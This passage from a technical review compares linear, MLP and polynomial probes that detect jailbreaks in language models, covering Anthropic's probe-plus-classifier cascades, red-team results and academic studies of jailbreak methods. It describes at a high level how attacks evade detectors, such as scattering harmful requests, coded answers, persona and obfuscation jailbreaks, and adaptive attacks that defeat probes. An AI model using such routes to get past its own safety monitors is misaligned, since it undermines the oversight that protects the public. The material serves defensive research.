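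Both models show that a linear probe can miss a feature that an MLP finds easily. They don't show how often this happens, because in one model the puzzle's designers planted the feature, and in the other the solver explicitly rewarded the network for defeating linear probes. Ordinary language model training includes no such reward. The models are also tiny and deal with eight surface properties of short texts, whereas a jailbreak detector has to find harm in long prompts whose writers are trying to hide it. If a linear probe fails on real jailbreaks, the cause could be the same as for "country", but it could equally be a wrong label, the wrong token or too little training data, none of which an MLP would fix.

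## Anthropic's linear probes on Claude

The strongest practical case for linear probes comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers tested linear probes on real jailbreak attempts, and the company then built one into the system that stops Claude from helping with weapons.

The first version of that system, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, used constitutional classifiers instead of probes. These are separate language models trained to flag harmful text. Other models write the training examples by following a "constitution", a list of rules about what Claude may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. A probe adds almost no computation because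 it reuses activations that Claude has already computed, but it was unclear how many more attacks a probe would miss than the classifiers did.

### Three linear probes against dedicated classifiers

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Half were requests for help with biological weapons and half were harmless. Many of the prompts were disguised, for example with jailbreak templates, other languages or ciphers. The test set had about 4,000 dangerous questions, some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a Claude model in earlier testing. It also had harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous.

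The detectors saw the prompt but not Claude's answer. The three probes differ in how they get from tokens to a score:

- The mean probe averages the activations over all tokens and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe has the same weights as the mean probe but scores every token separately and keeps a running average of the scores.
- The suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and scores only the final token.

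The moving-average probe updates its average after each token:

new average = 0.5 × token's score + 0.5 × old average

The prompt's final score is the highest value the running average reaches. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 0.1, except for four consecutive tokens in a dangerous passage, which each score 0.9. The running average rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, so the prompt scores 0.85. A plain average of the token scores would be 0.103, hardly different from a harmless prompt's. A single stray token at 0.9 would raise the running average only to 0.5.

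Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the detectors by log-space AUROC, which measures the detection rate at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in that rate. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore gets half the weight, compared with less than 1% in ordinary AUROC.

For comparison, Anthropic also trained four dedicated classifiers, smaller language models that took 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model.

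| Detector | Cost (% of main model) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | about 0.1 | worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | about 0.1 | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3 | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | about 4.25 | close to the 25% classifier |

The compute figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. The true figure for a linear probe is probably far lower than 0.1%, because the probe takes so few operations.

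The mean and moving-average probes have the same weights and differ only in aggregation. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, while the moving-average probe did better than a classifier more than three times that size. A developer who had tested only the mean probe might have blamed its poor results on its linear decision boundary.

### What a single retrained layer adds

The last row of the table describes a non-linear detector. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied the main model's final layer and retrained the copy to complete a sentence about whether the prompt was harmful. Claude still used the original layer for its normal answers. The copy contains both attention and an MLP, so it can gather information from earlier tokens and combine features in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

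The suffix probe is the fairest comparison for the retrained layer, because both read the prompt followed by a question about harm. The retrained layer did clearly better, so the linear probe missed usable information in the activations. That information may have been in a combination of features, but the retrained layer's attention could also have found relevant tokens that the final activation summarised poorly.

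Retraining more layers did not clearly improve detection. With the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers retrained, detection stayed slightly below that of the fully retrained model, and any differences among these four versions were within the variation between training runs.

The retrained layers did as well on the test set as some dedicated classifiers, but made larger errors than those classifiers on data like their training set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the larger model's representations generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. If so, detectors that read a large model's activations, including linear probes, would have an advantage over a small separate model even when they fit the training data less well.

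The study also tried a cascade. A cheap detector screened every prompt, and a full-size classifier checked only those above a threshold. The cost is

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless prompts sent on. With a probe at 0.1%, a second stage that costs as much as the main model, and 5% of prompts sent on, the total is 5.1% of the main model's cost. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in detection. For total costs below 5%, the moving-average probe was the best first stage.

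None of these tests included attackers who were trying to beat the probes. The people who wrote the 2,500 jailbreaks had attacked a different model that had different classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. A cascade adds another weakness, because a prompt that gets past the first stage never reaches the second.

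### Scoring an answer while Claude writes it

Anthropic's first classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and they missed some attacks. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others got Claude to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a reader who hadn't seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced this system with a classifier that reads the whole exchange, which halved the rate of serious jailbreaks per attempt but used 50% more compute.

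The activations a probe reads already contain this context, because attention carries it over from the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that produces a new score at every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. They changed the basic method in three ways.

**All layers.** The probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector. Its score at a token is

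z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b

where h₁ to h_L are the activations at the L layers and each layer has its own weights. The probe is still linear, but it can read a different direction at each layer. This may help if a later layer has already combined features that an earlier one represents separately, though the study did not test whether this explains the benefit.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, such a probe has 188,416 weights and takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

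During training, the probe smooths its scores by averaging z over the last 16 tokens before converting the result to a probability. Suppose the threshold is 0. If fifteen tokens in a harmless passage score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the probe doesn't flag the passage. It would flag a passage in which all sixteen tokens score 1. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a moving average that requires storing only one number between tokens.

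**A softmax-weighted loss.** The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question. One later includes a request for help with a weapon and is labelled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labelled 0. A standard loss applies each exchange's label to all its tokens, so it pushes the predicted probability of harm for the shared opening towards 0.5. That would be close to a false alarm, since the opening is harmless in both exchanges.

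The softmax-weighted loss multiplies the error at token t by

weight of t = exp(z_t/τ) / sum of exp(z/τ) over all scored tokens

where z is now the smoothed score and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Anthropic used τ = 1. Suppose the harmful exchange has just two scored tokens, one in the opening with z = −4 and one in the harmful part with z = 4. Their predicted probabilities of harm are 0.018 and 0.982. Since the label is 1, the errors (minus the logarithm of the probability) are 4.02 and 0.02. A plain average gives a loss of 2.02, nearly all of it from the correct prediction about the opening. The softmax weights are 0.0003 and 0.9997, so the loss is only 0.02.

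The same weighting also increases the loss from false alarms. If 99 tokens in a harmless exchange score −4 and one scores 4, the plain average loss is 0.06, while the softmax-weighted loss is 3.9. This fits how the detector is used, since a single high score is enough to stop the answer.

McKenzie and colleagues also used softmax weights, but to combine token scores into a single classification of a finished text. Anthropic uses them only to weight the errors during training, and its probe keeps a running score.

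### How well the probe did

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards so that its developers can fix them. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used as training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

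When it used all layers, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than a dedicated classifier built from a small internal model, and almost as well as one about three times that size, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The true attack success rate may be higher, because the test counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged the answer at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared.

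All three changes helped. The attack success rate was highest without smoothing or softmax weighting, lower with either one and lowest with both. Probes did worse with windows shorter or much longer than about 16 tokens, with fewer layers, or with either of two other loss functions built around the highest score reached so far.

The linear probe learned from only about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding the rest did not improve it, possibly because it had already learned everything a flat boundary could express. If so, a larger probe might benefit from the remaining data.

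The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the dedicated classifiers did, though the study doesn't say how many more. The 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat may therefore not hold for scientific requests. WildChat conversations cover all kinds of topics, while benign chemistry and biology questions are especially hard for a weapons detector to distinguish from harmful ones. A probe that mainly added up signs of a technical subject and signs of danger would make this kind of error, but the study did not investigate the cause.

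Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues took a weighted average of the two detectors' scores before applying the sigmoid. This combination missed fewer attacks than an average of the two dedicated classifiers. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

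The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked the jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two dedicated classifiers did. All three were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe reads the activations of the model under attack, while the others process the text with their own models.

### The probe in a working cascade

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange, and exchanges above a threshold go to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

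final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

(Google DeepMind has built a comparable cascade for its Gemini models.)

Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which is fewer than 1% of those the probe sent. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

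Red-teamers then made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

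| System | Cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refused traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computation figures are the most convincing. Replacing the first classifier with a probe cut the cascade's computation by a factor of eight, and Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% more computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

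The gain in robustness is less certain. The system with the probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the older cascade of two classifiers. But at the older cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of producing one or none. Even at the first system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The guarded models and some of the test questions also changed between rounds. The results are good evidence that the probe greatly reduced computation without an obvious loss of protection, but weaker evidence that it made Claude safer.

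Whether the refusal rate fell also depends on the comparison. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published for its original classifiers to 0.05%. But in the newer study's measurements, the cascade with the probe refused somewhat more traffic than the cascade without it.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. The red-teaming does not test this claim separately, because the attackers faced the probe and the classifier together. There is evidence against the claim, at least for simple probes, since the one in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* missed every prompt from an adaptive attack. The bounty programme that recruits Anthropic's red-teamers also misses some jailbreaks. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject,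 for the older cascade of two classifiers.

### A linear probe inside a non-linear system

The probe is linear at each token, but the system as a whole is non-linear. The classifier is a full language model, and one high score anywhere in an answer can trigger a check. The cascade also refuses an exchange only if the probe's score exceeds one threshold and the combined score exceeds another.

Suppose these thresholds are 0 and 1. An exchange that would score −1 on the probe and 10 on the classifier would have a combined score of 3.95, which is above the second threshold, so using the weighted sum alone would flag it. The cascade lets it through because the probe's score is below 0 and the classifier never runs.

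If the probe were the only detector, it would have to keep its false positive rate near 0.05%. As a first stage, it can raise a hundred times as many alarms, provided that few attacks score below its threshold. The classifier can then correct many of the errors caused by the probe's linear boundary, such as flagging a harmless question that shares some features with a dangerous one, but it cannot catch attacks that the probe missed.

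Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not compare their linear probe with an MLP probe in the main experiments or in the appendix, which covers loss functions, window lengths and the weights for combining detectors. Their results show that a linear probe can work well in a cascade, but not whether a non-linear probe would work better. The retrained layer from 2025 is the closest thing to such a comparison in either study.

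Comparing an MLP probe with the linear probe would be useful because the second stage accounts for nearly all of the cascade's compute. An MLP probe that caught the same attacks but sent on half as much traffic would roughly halve the system's compute, since the probe itself uses very little. That saving would be modest because the whole system adds only about 1% to compute. An MLP probe would be more valuable if it caught attacks that the linear probe misses.

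### Probes on later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended its probes from weapons to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 included probes that flag possible misuse while Claude is still responding. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 described the same two stages as before, in which a probe screens all traffic and the final decision combines the probe's verdict with that of a language model classifier. On most interfaces, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests this system flags.

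In one test, the model had to write working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This shows that they recognise long offensive cyber tasks, but it provides little evidence about jailbreaks because the test did not disguise the tasks.

Some false alarms on Fable 5 were deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and made this margin wider than on earlier models, so a request had to look clearly safe to get through.

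Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same combination of a probe and a classifier. Anthropic reports that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. It calls the first stage of both Fable systems only "a probe", so these newer probes may or may not be linear.

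## Linear and non-linear probes on thirty-five jailbreak methods

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs* (2025), Nathalie Kirch and colleagues compared linear and MLP probes on the same activations, using open models. Anthropic's studies never compared the two on the same activations. Kirch and colleagues concluded that "features linked to jailbreak success are encoded non-linearly", although their linear probes were at least as accurate as their MLP probes on known attacks. They based this conclusion on how the probes transfer between layers and on what happens when a probe is used to change the model's activations.

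### Ten thousand attempts and three probes

Kirch and colleagues rewrote each of 300 harmful requests using 35 attack methods. Some methods give the model an unethical persona, some ask for the answer as an encyclopedia article, and others disguise the words by swapping letters for digits. Together with the original requests, this makes 10,800 prompts.

The researchers ran these prompts on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A language model from the HarmBench benchmark graded the answers. It counted an attack as successful if the answer carried out the request, even with warnings, but not if the answer was vague.

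Most jailbreak attempts failed. About 36% succeeded on Ministral-8B, which has no explicit safety training, compared with 12% on Qwen and between 5% and 8% on the other three models. The researchers discarded most of the failures so that the data had equal numbers of successes and failures. They trained the probes on 80% of this data and tested them on the rest.

All 10,800 prompts contain a harmful request, so the probes learn to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The results don't measure false alarms on benign traffic.

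Each probe reads only the activation at the prompt's final token. The linear probe is a logistic regression. The MLP probe has one hidden layer of eight ReLU units, which gives it about 32,800 parameters for a 4,096-entry activation. The third probe is a small transformer that turns the activation into a sequence of eight vectors and processes them with two attention layers.

In the main experiments, the probes take as input the activations averaged over all layers. Unlike Anthropic's all-layer probe, a linear probe on this average has to use the same weights at every layer.

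### Accuracy on known attacks

The table gives each probe's accuracy on test prompts from attack methods that also appear in its training data.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Transformer | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77% | 75% | 70% | 234 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 86% | 88% | 290 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 81% | 81% | 197 |
| Ministral-8B | 89% | 87% | 88% | 1,138 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81% | 81% | 79% | 498 |

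The linear probe matched or beat the MLP on all five models. Over all 2,357 test prompts, the linear probes made 351 errors and the MLPs 384. The gaps on individual models could be due to chance, and Kirch and colleagues call the differences in accuracy modest. In an earlier workshop version of the study, which used a single layer of Gemma, the linear probe led the MLP by more, 93% to 87%.

Part of the difference comes from where each probe puts its threshold. On Ministral, the MLP caught 508 of 554 successful attacks and the linear probe caught 503, but the MLP flagged 102 of 584 failed attacks, compared with 78 for the linear probe. AUROC would measure the quality of the scores independently of the threshold, but the study reports only accuracy.

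The MLP also could not fit the training data much better than a linear probe could. Even the largest training set, Ministral's, has only about 4,550 prompts, and a linear probe on 4,096 entries can fit nearly any labelling of that many. The hidden units could therefore help only by improving generalisation to the test prompts, which they did not do. Eight units is a small MLP, but the researchers had tried other sizes for the workshop version and found that eight worked best.

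A probe can also be accurate on known attacks by recognising the attack method. Suppose one method succeeds on 240 of 300 requests and another on only 12 of 300. A balanced sample keeps all 252 successes and a random 252 of the 348 failures, about 43 from the first method and 209 from the second. A probe that predicts success for every prompt from the first method and failure for every prompt from the second is right on about 449 of the 504 prompts, or 89%, without using any information about the request.

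When the researchers plotted Gemma's activations for the workshop version, prompts from the same attack method formed clusters. They acknowledged that the probes might be predicting the type of attack instead of whether it succeeded. Both linear and non-linear probes could use this shortcut.

### The same requests in training and testing

The study's data split is another source of inflated accuracy. Kirch and colleagues describe splitting the prompts at random and mention no step to keep all versions of a request together. Since each request has 36 versions, some will usually end up in the training data and others in the test data.

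Llama-3.2-3B has the smallest balanced dataset, with about 985 prompts. If those prompts were spread evenly over the 300 requests, a random split would leave about 97% of the test prompts sharing a request with at least one training prompt. For Ministral, which has about 5,700 prompts, nearly all test prompts would share one.

This matters because models answer some harmful requests more readily than others. A probe could learn that a particular request tends to succeed and recognise it when it appears with a different jailbreak method, so the accuracies in the table may be too high for both probes. If anything, memorising requests should favour the MLP, which has more capacity for it, so this doesn't explain why the MLP failed to beat the linear probe.

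Repeating each request across methods helps separate the effect of the request from the effect of the attack, as Kirch and colleagues point out. But a test of whether a probe generalises has to hold out whole requests. *Beyond AUROC* addresses the opposite flaw in its own data, where all the released examples of one suffix attack make the same underlying request. To fix this, it uses 850 examples, each with a different request. It also removes any overlap between its calibration and evaluation data.

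### Accuracy on attack methods left out of training

A deployed detector will face attacks that its developer has never seen. To simulate this, Kirch and colleagues took the most successful attack methods on each model, trained the probes on all but one of them, and tested the probes on the one left out. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the same design but limits the final test to the five jailbreak types with the most examples.

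The table gives the average accuracy over the held-out methods. The last column, calculated from the study's success rates, gives the lowest score on any of these methods for a rule that always predicts the attack will fail.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Transformer | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 47% | 52% | 61% | at least 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 55% | 56% | at least 60% |
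| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 55% | 62% | at least 86% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 74% | 76% | unclear |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 51% | 48% | unclear |

Except on Ministral, every average is below 70%, and many individual results are below 50%, the level the study marks as random guessing. The MLP did worse than the linear probe on both Llama models and on Ministral. It did better on Gemma and Qwen, but reached only about 50%.

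These results do not support the idea that success depends on a non-linear feature shared by many attacks. An MLP that had found such a feature should have transferred better than the linear probe. All three probes may have learned features specific to the training attacks, though poor transfer can have other causes.

### How a probe can score below chance

The 50% baseline is wrong here because successful attacks cannot make up half of each test set. Each held-out method has 300 prompts, one per request. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best method succeeds about 14% of the time, or on about 42 prompts. A rule that always predicts failure would be right on the other 258, or 86%.

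A probe can be much less accurate than this rule even if it ranks the prompts perfectly. Suppose the 258 failures score between 1 and 2, the 42 successes score between 3 and 4, and the threshold is 0. The probe predicts success for all 300 prompts and gets only 14% right, although its AUROC is 1. A threshold of 2.5 would classify every prompt correctly.

This can happen if the new attack resembles training attacks that often worked. The resemblance raises the score of every prompt that uses the attack, whatever the request. The balanced training data makes the problem worse because it fits the probe to a 50% success rate, while most of the held-out attacks usually fail. The probe's scores may still help distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, with only the threshold in the wrong place.

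The same effect may help explain why the probes did so well on Ministral. The most effective attack on that model works more than 90% of the time, so a probe that always predicted success for that attack would be right on more than 90% of its prompts. Kirch and colleagues attribute the exception to Ministral's lack of safety training. The two explanations are compatible, since a model without safety training is easier to jailbreak.

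The workshop version balanced the successes and failures in its held-out tests on Gemma, which removes this problem. The linear probe averaged 64% and the MLP 59%, but each scored below 50% on some methods, which is worse than giving every prompt the same answer. Some of these low scores may be noise, since the smallest set has only 62 prompts and a standard error of about six percentage points. Where a low score isn't noise, the probe must be wrong more often than right about which prompts succeed.

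That can happen when a feature predicts failure in some attacks and success in others. Suppose garbled text usually goes with failure in the training data, because the model cannot decode the requests and gives useless answers. The probe learns a negative weight for garbling. In a new attack, the model can read the garbled text but its safety training fails on it, so more garbling makes success more likely. The probe then gives its lowest scores to the attempts most likely to work.

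*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found weights that behave like this in linear probes for malicious prompts. Fomin used 18 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 in this test. To find out why, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a long list of more interpretable features, most of them zero. Across models, 28% to 44% of the most important features had weights that depended heavily on the choice of training datasets. Removing a single dataset changed the sign of some weights.

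Many of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. In the Kirch study, a probe can use a weaker version of this shortcut by recognising the attack method, because most methods nearly always fail on most of the models. In both cases, the probe can learn a linear feature that works in training but leads to wrong predictions elsewhere.

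### Different mechanisms can still be linear

Kirch and colleagues take the poor transfer as evidence that successful jailbreaks from different methods exploit "different, non-linear prompt features". There is some support for the claim that the features are different, but the held-out test does not show that they are non-linear. If each attack had its own linear feature, a probe trained on the other attacks would also fail, because it would not have learned to give the new feature any weight.

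There is also evidence that jailbreaks share a mechanism. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 26 types of jailbreak applied to 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they calculated a direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations with and without the jailbreak. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, all the directions pointed partly the same way, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66.

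Ball and colleagues then subtracted the direction for one jailbreak type from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. The model refused many of the prompts it had answered. Subtracting a random vector of the same length had much less effect. Even subtracting the direction for optimised nonsense suffixes made attacks written in ordinary language less successful.

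These results are consistent with the failure of the probes, because Ball and colleagues compare a jailbroken prompt with the plain request, while the probes have to predict which jailbroken prompts will work. Many attacks might push the activations in a similar direction but succeed only when they push far enough for the particular model and request. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect.

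### Transfer between layers

Kirch and colleagues next report that non-linear probes transfer better than linear ones when trained on a single layer and tested on all the others. The table gives the average accuracy on the other layers and, in brackets, the share of layer pairs on which accuracy exceeded 80%.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 59.3% (0%) | 60.2% (0%) | 57.5% (0%) |
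| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% (6.8%) | 61.8% (12.4%) | 60.2% (5.2%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.8% (9.5%) | 64.9% (14.8%) | 59.9% (2.1%) |
| Ministral-8B | 66.5% (16.6%) | 67.6% (32.6%) | 63.7% (16.2%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.3% (0%) | 57.2% (0.6%) | 55.2% (0.1%) |

The MLP is ahead on every model, but its average lead ranges from 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The figures in brackets make the difference look larger because they count only the pairs that pass a fixed cutoff. On Ministral, the MLP leads by 1.1 points in average accuracy but has almost twice as many pairs above 80%. The transformer probe is also non-linear, but it transferred worse than the linear probe on four of the five models.

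Even a large advantage here would not show that success is encoded non-linearly, because a linear probe can transfer poorly between layers even when the feature is linear at both. Suppose an activation has two entries, and a feature appears in the first entry at layer 10 but in the second at layer 20. A linear probe trained at either layer detects the feature perfectly at that layer. At the other layer, it relies on an entry unrelated to the feature, so it does no better than chance. The transfer fails because the feature's direction has changed.

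An MLP may be more robust to such changes, perhaps because its hidden units pick up several related signals, some of which persist from one layer to the next. That would be useful to someone who had to apply one probe at many layers. But a developer building a jailbreak monitor can choose a layer and train the probe there, so the probe only needs to be accurate at that layer.

### Changing the model's activations

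The main argument for non-linearity comes from interventions. If using a probe to change the activations also changes the model's behaviour, the probe has found something that affects that behaviour, not just something correlated with it. Kirch and colleagues used each probe to push activations towards either a successful or a failed jailbreak, and measured how often the model complied with 100 plain harmful requests. They limited the interventions to settings that left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged. On average, interventions guided by the MLP changed compliance more than those guided by the linear probe, in both directions.

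The two interventions differed in how they changed activations, as well as in the shape of the probe. The linear method added the same multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activation at every token. The MLP method adjusted each activation in repeated small steps along the gradient (the direction that changes the probe's score fastest) to move the score towards a target. It could therefore change an activation more when its score was further from the target.

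A linear probe can also be used in this way. If a token has score s and the target is t, the change to its activation is

change = ((t − s) / (w·w)) × w

which moves the score exactly to t. Suppose two tokens score 5 and −4, and the aim is to bring both to −5, which predicts a failed jailbreak. The first score has to fall by 10 and the second by 1. A fixed shift that lowers every score by 5 leaves the first token at 0 and pushes the second to −9, so it is too weak for one and too strong for the other. The study did not test a linear probe with a target, so the MLP's advantage could come from adjusting the change to each token.

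The search for good settings was also uneven. The researchers tried five strengths in each direction for the linear probe, but 24 combinations of target and step size for the MLP.

Even when a feature is linear, adding a probe's weights to the activation can also be a poor way to change it. Suppose an activation has two entries, x = f + n and y = n, where f is the feature and n is unrelated noise. The best linear probe is x − y, with weights (1, −1), because subtracting y removes the noise. But when the feature grows by 1, the activation changes by (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights therefore also lowers y, which is unrelated to the feature, and this may disturb the model in other ways.

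Averaging avoids this problem if the noise has the same average in both groups, because the difference between the two averages then lies along (1, 0). Zhao and colleagues built their harmfulness and refusal directions this way, and Ball and colleagues used the same method for their jailbreak directions. In both studies, shifting activations along these directions changed how often models refused. Weak results from shifting along a classifier's weights are therefore not evidence that no linear direction controls the behaviour.

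The MLP's advantage also depends on which activations the probes were trained on. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the probes on the average over all layers but intervened at one middle layer. When they trained the probes on that middle layer instead, the linear probe changed average compliance more than the MLP in both directions. In that test they checked only that the answers were coherent, not that general knowledge was intact, so the linear interventions may have done more damage. In the workshop version, however, the MLP did better on Gemma even with probes trained on a single layer. The interventions show that the probes can be used to find changes to the activations that affect compliance, but the ranking of linear and MLP probes varies too much between set-ups to determine how the model encodes jailbreak success.

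## Polynomial probes that add feature interactions to a linear probe

Kirch and colleagues trained their probes on a few thousand prompts at most, and their MLP had only eight hidden units. Oldfield and colleagues ran a better test of what non-linear probes can do, using about 69,000 training prompts and probes with more than a million parameters. They also designed the truncated polynomial classifier. It starts as a linear probe and adds products of activation entries, so a developer can see how much each added term improves the result.

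### From a weighted sum to products

Let z be a prompt's activation, averaged over all its tokens, with entries z₁, z₂ and so on. The probe's score is

s = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

The constant and the first sum make up a linear probe. The second sum gives a weight to every pair of entries, the third to every triple, and so on. The degree is the largest number of entries multiplied together in any term. As before, a sigmoid turns the score into a probability, and the probe flags a prompt if its score is above 0.

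Suppose an activation has only two entries, the linear part is z₁ + z₂ − 2.5, and the quadratic part is z₁z₂.

| (z₁, z₂) | Linear score | Product | Total score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| (2, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| (0, 2) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The linear part gives all three prompts the same score and flags none of them. Adding the product flags only the first prompt. No choice of linear weights could do this, because (1, 1) lies halfway between the other two points.

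### Replacing billions of weights with 64 directions

Giving every product its own weight is practical when an activation has two entries, but not when it has thousands. Each activation in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 5,376 entries.

| Highest degree | Parameters with a weight for every product | Parameters in low-rank form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,377 | 5,377 |
| 2 | 28.9 million | 349,505 |
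| 3 | 155 billion | 693,633 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1,381,889 |

The middle column counts the same product several times, since z₁z₂z₃ equals z₃z₁z₂. But even with one weight per distinct triple, a degree-three probe would have about 26 billion parameters, nearly as many as Gemma.

Oldfield and colleagues therefore replace the degree-k part with

λ₁(z·u₁)ᵏ + λ₂(z·u₂)ᵏ + … + λ_R(z·u_R)ᵏ

Each u is a direction in activation space. The probe computes the weighted sum z·u, raises it to the power k and multiplies the result by λ, which can be positive or negative. Every degree has its own directions and λs. The rank, R, is the number of directions. With R = 64, each degree above the first adds 64 × 5,376 + 64 = 344,128 parameters.

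Powers of sums can stand in for products because squaring a sum creates products: (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². A second square removes the unwanted terms:

z₁z₂ = ¼(z₁ + z₂)² − ¼(z₁ − z₂)²

So the quadratic part of the example needs only the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with λs of ¼ and −¼. Since a pure product needs two directions, a probe of rank 64 can represent 32 products of unrelated pairs of features. Ranks from 32 to 256 gave similar results, but probes of rank 1 often failed to improve reliably on the linear probe. Raising the degree from five to ten brought little improvement.

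Higher-degree terms are more sensitive to the size of z·u. If z·u doubles, a linear term doubles, but a degree-five term grows 32-fold. Higher-degree terms also shrink faster when averaging over tokens dilutes a harmful passage. If the passage fills a tenth of the prompt, its contribution to z shrinks to a tenth, and its contribution to a product of two entries of z shrinks to roughly a hundredth. The higher-degree terms may therefore be least useful on long prompts with a short harmful part.

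### Training one degree at a time

Oldfield and colleagues first fit a linear probe by logistic regression and freeze its parameters. They then add the quadratic part and train only its parameters to reduce the error of the total score. They freeze those too and repeat the process for each degree up to five.

Each new part learns mainly from prompts that the earlier parts got wrong or were unsure about because, as in logistic regression, larger errors lead to larger corrections. If the prompt at (1, 1) is harmful, the linear probe's probability of 0.38 is off by 0.62. For a harmful prompt that already has a probability of 0.99, the error is only 0.01.

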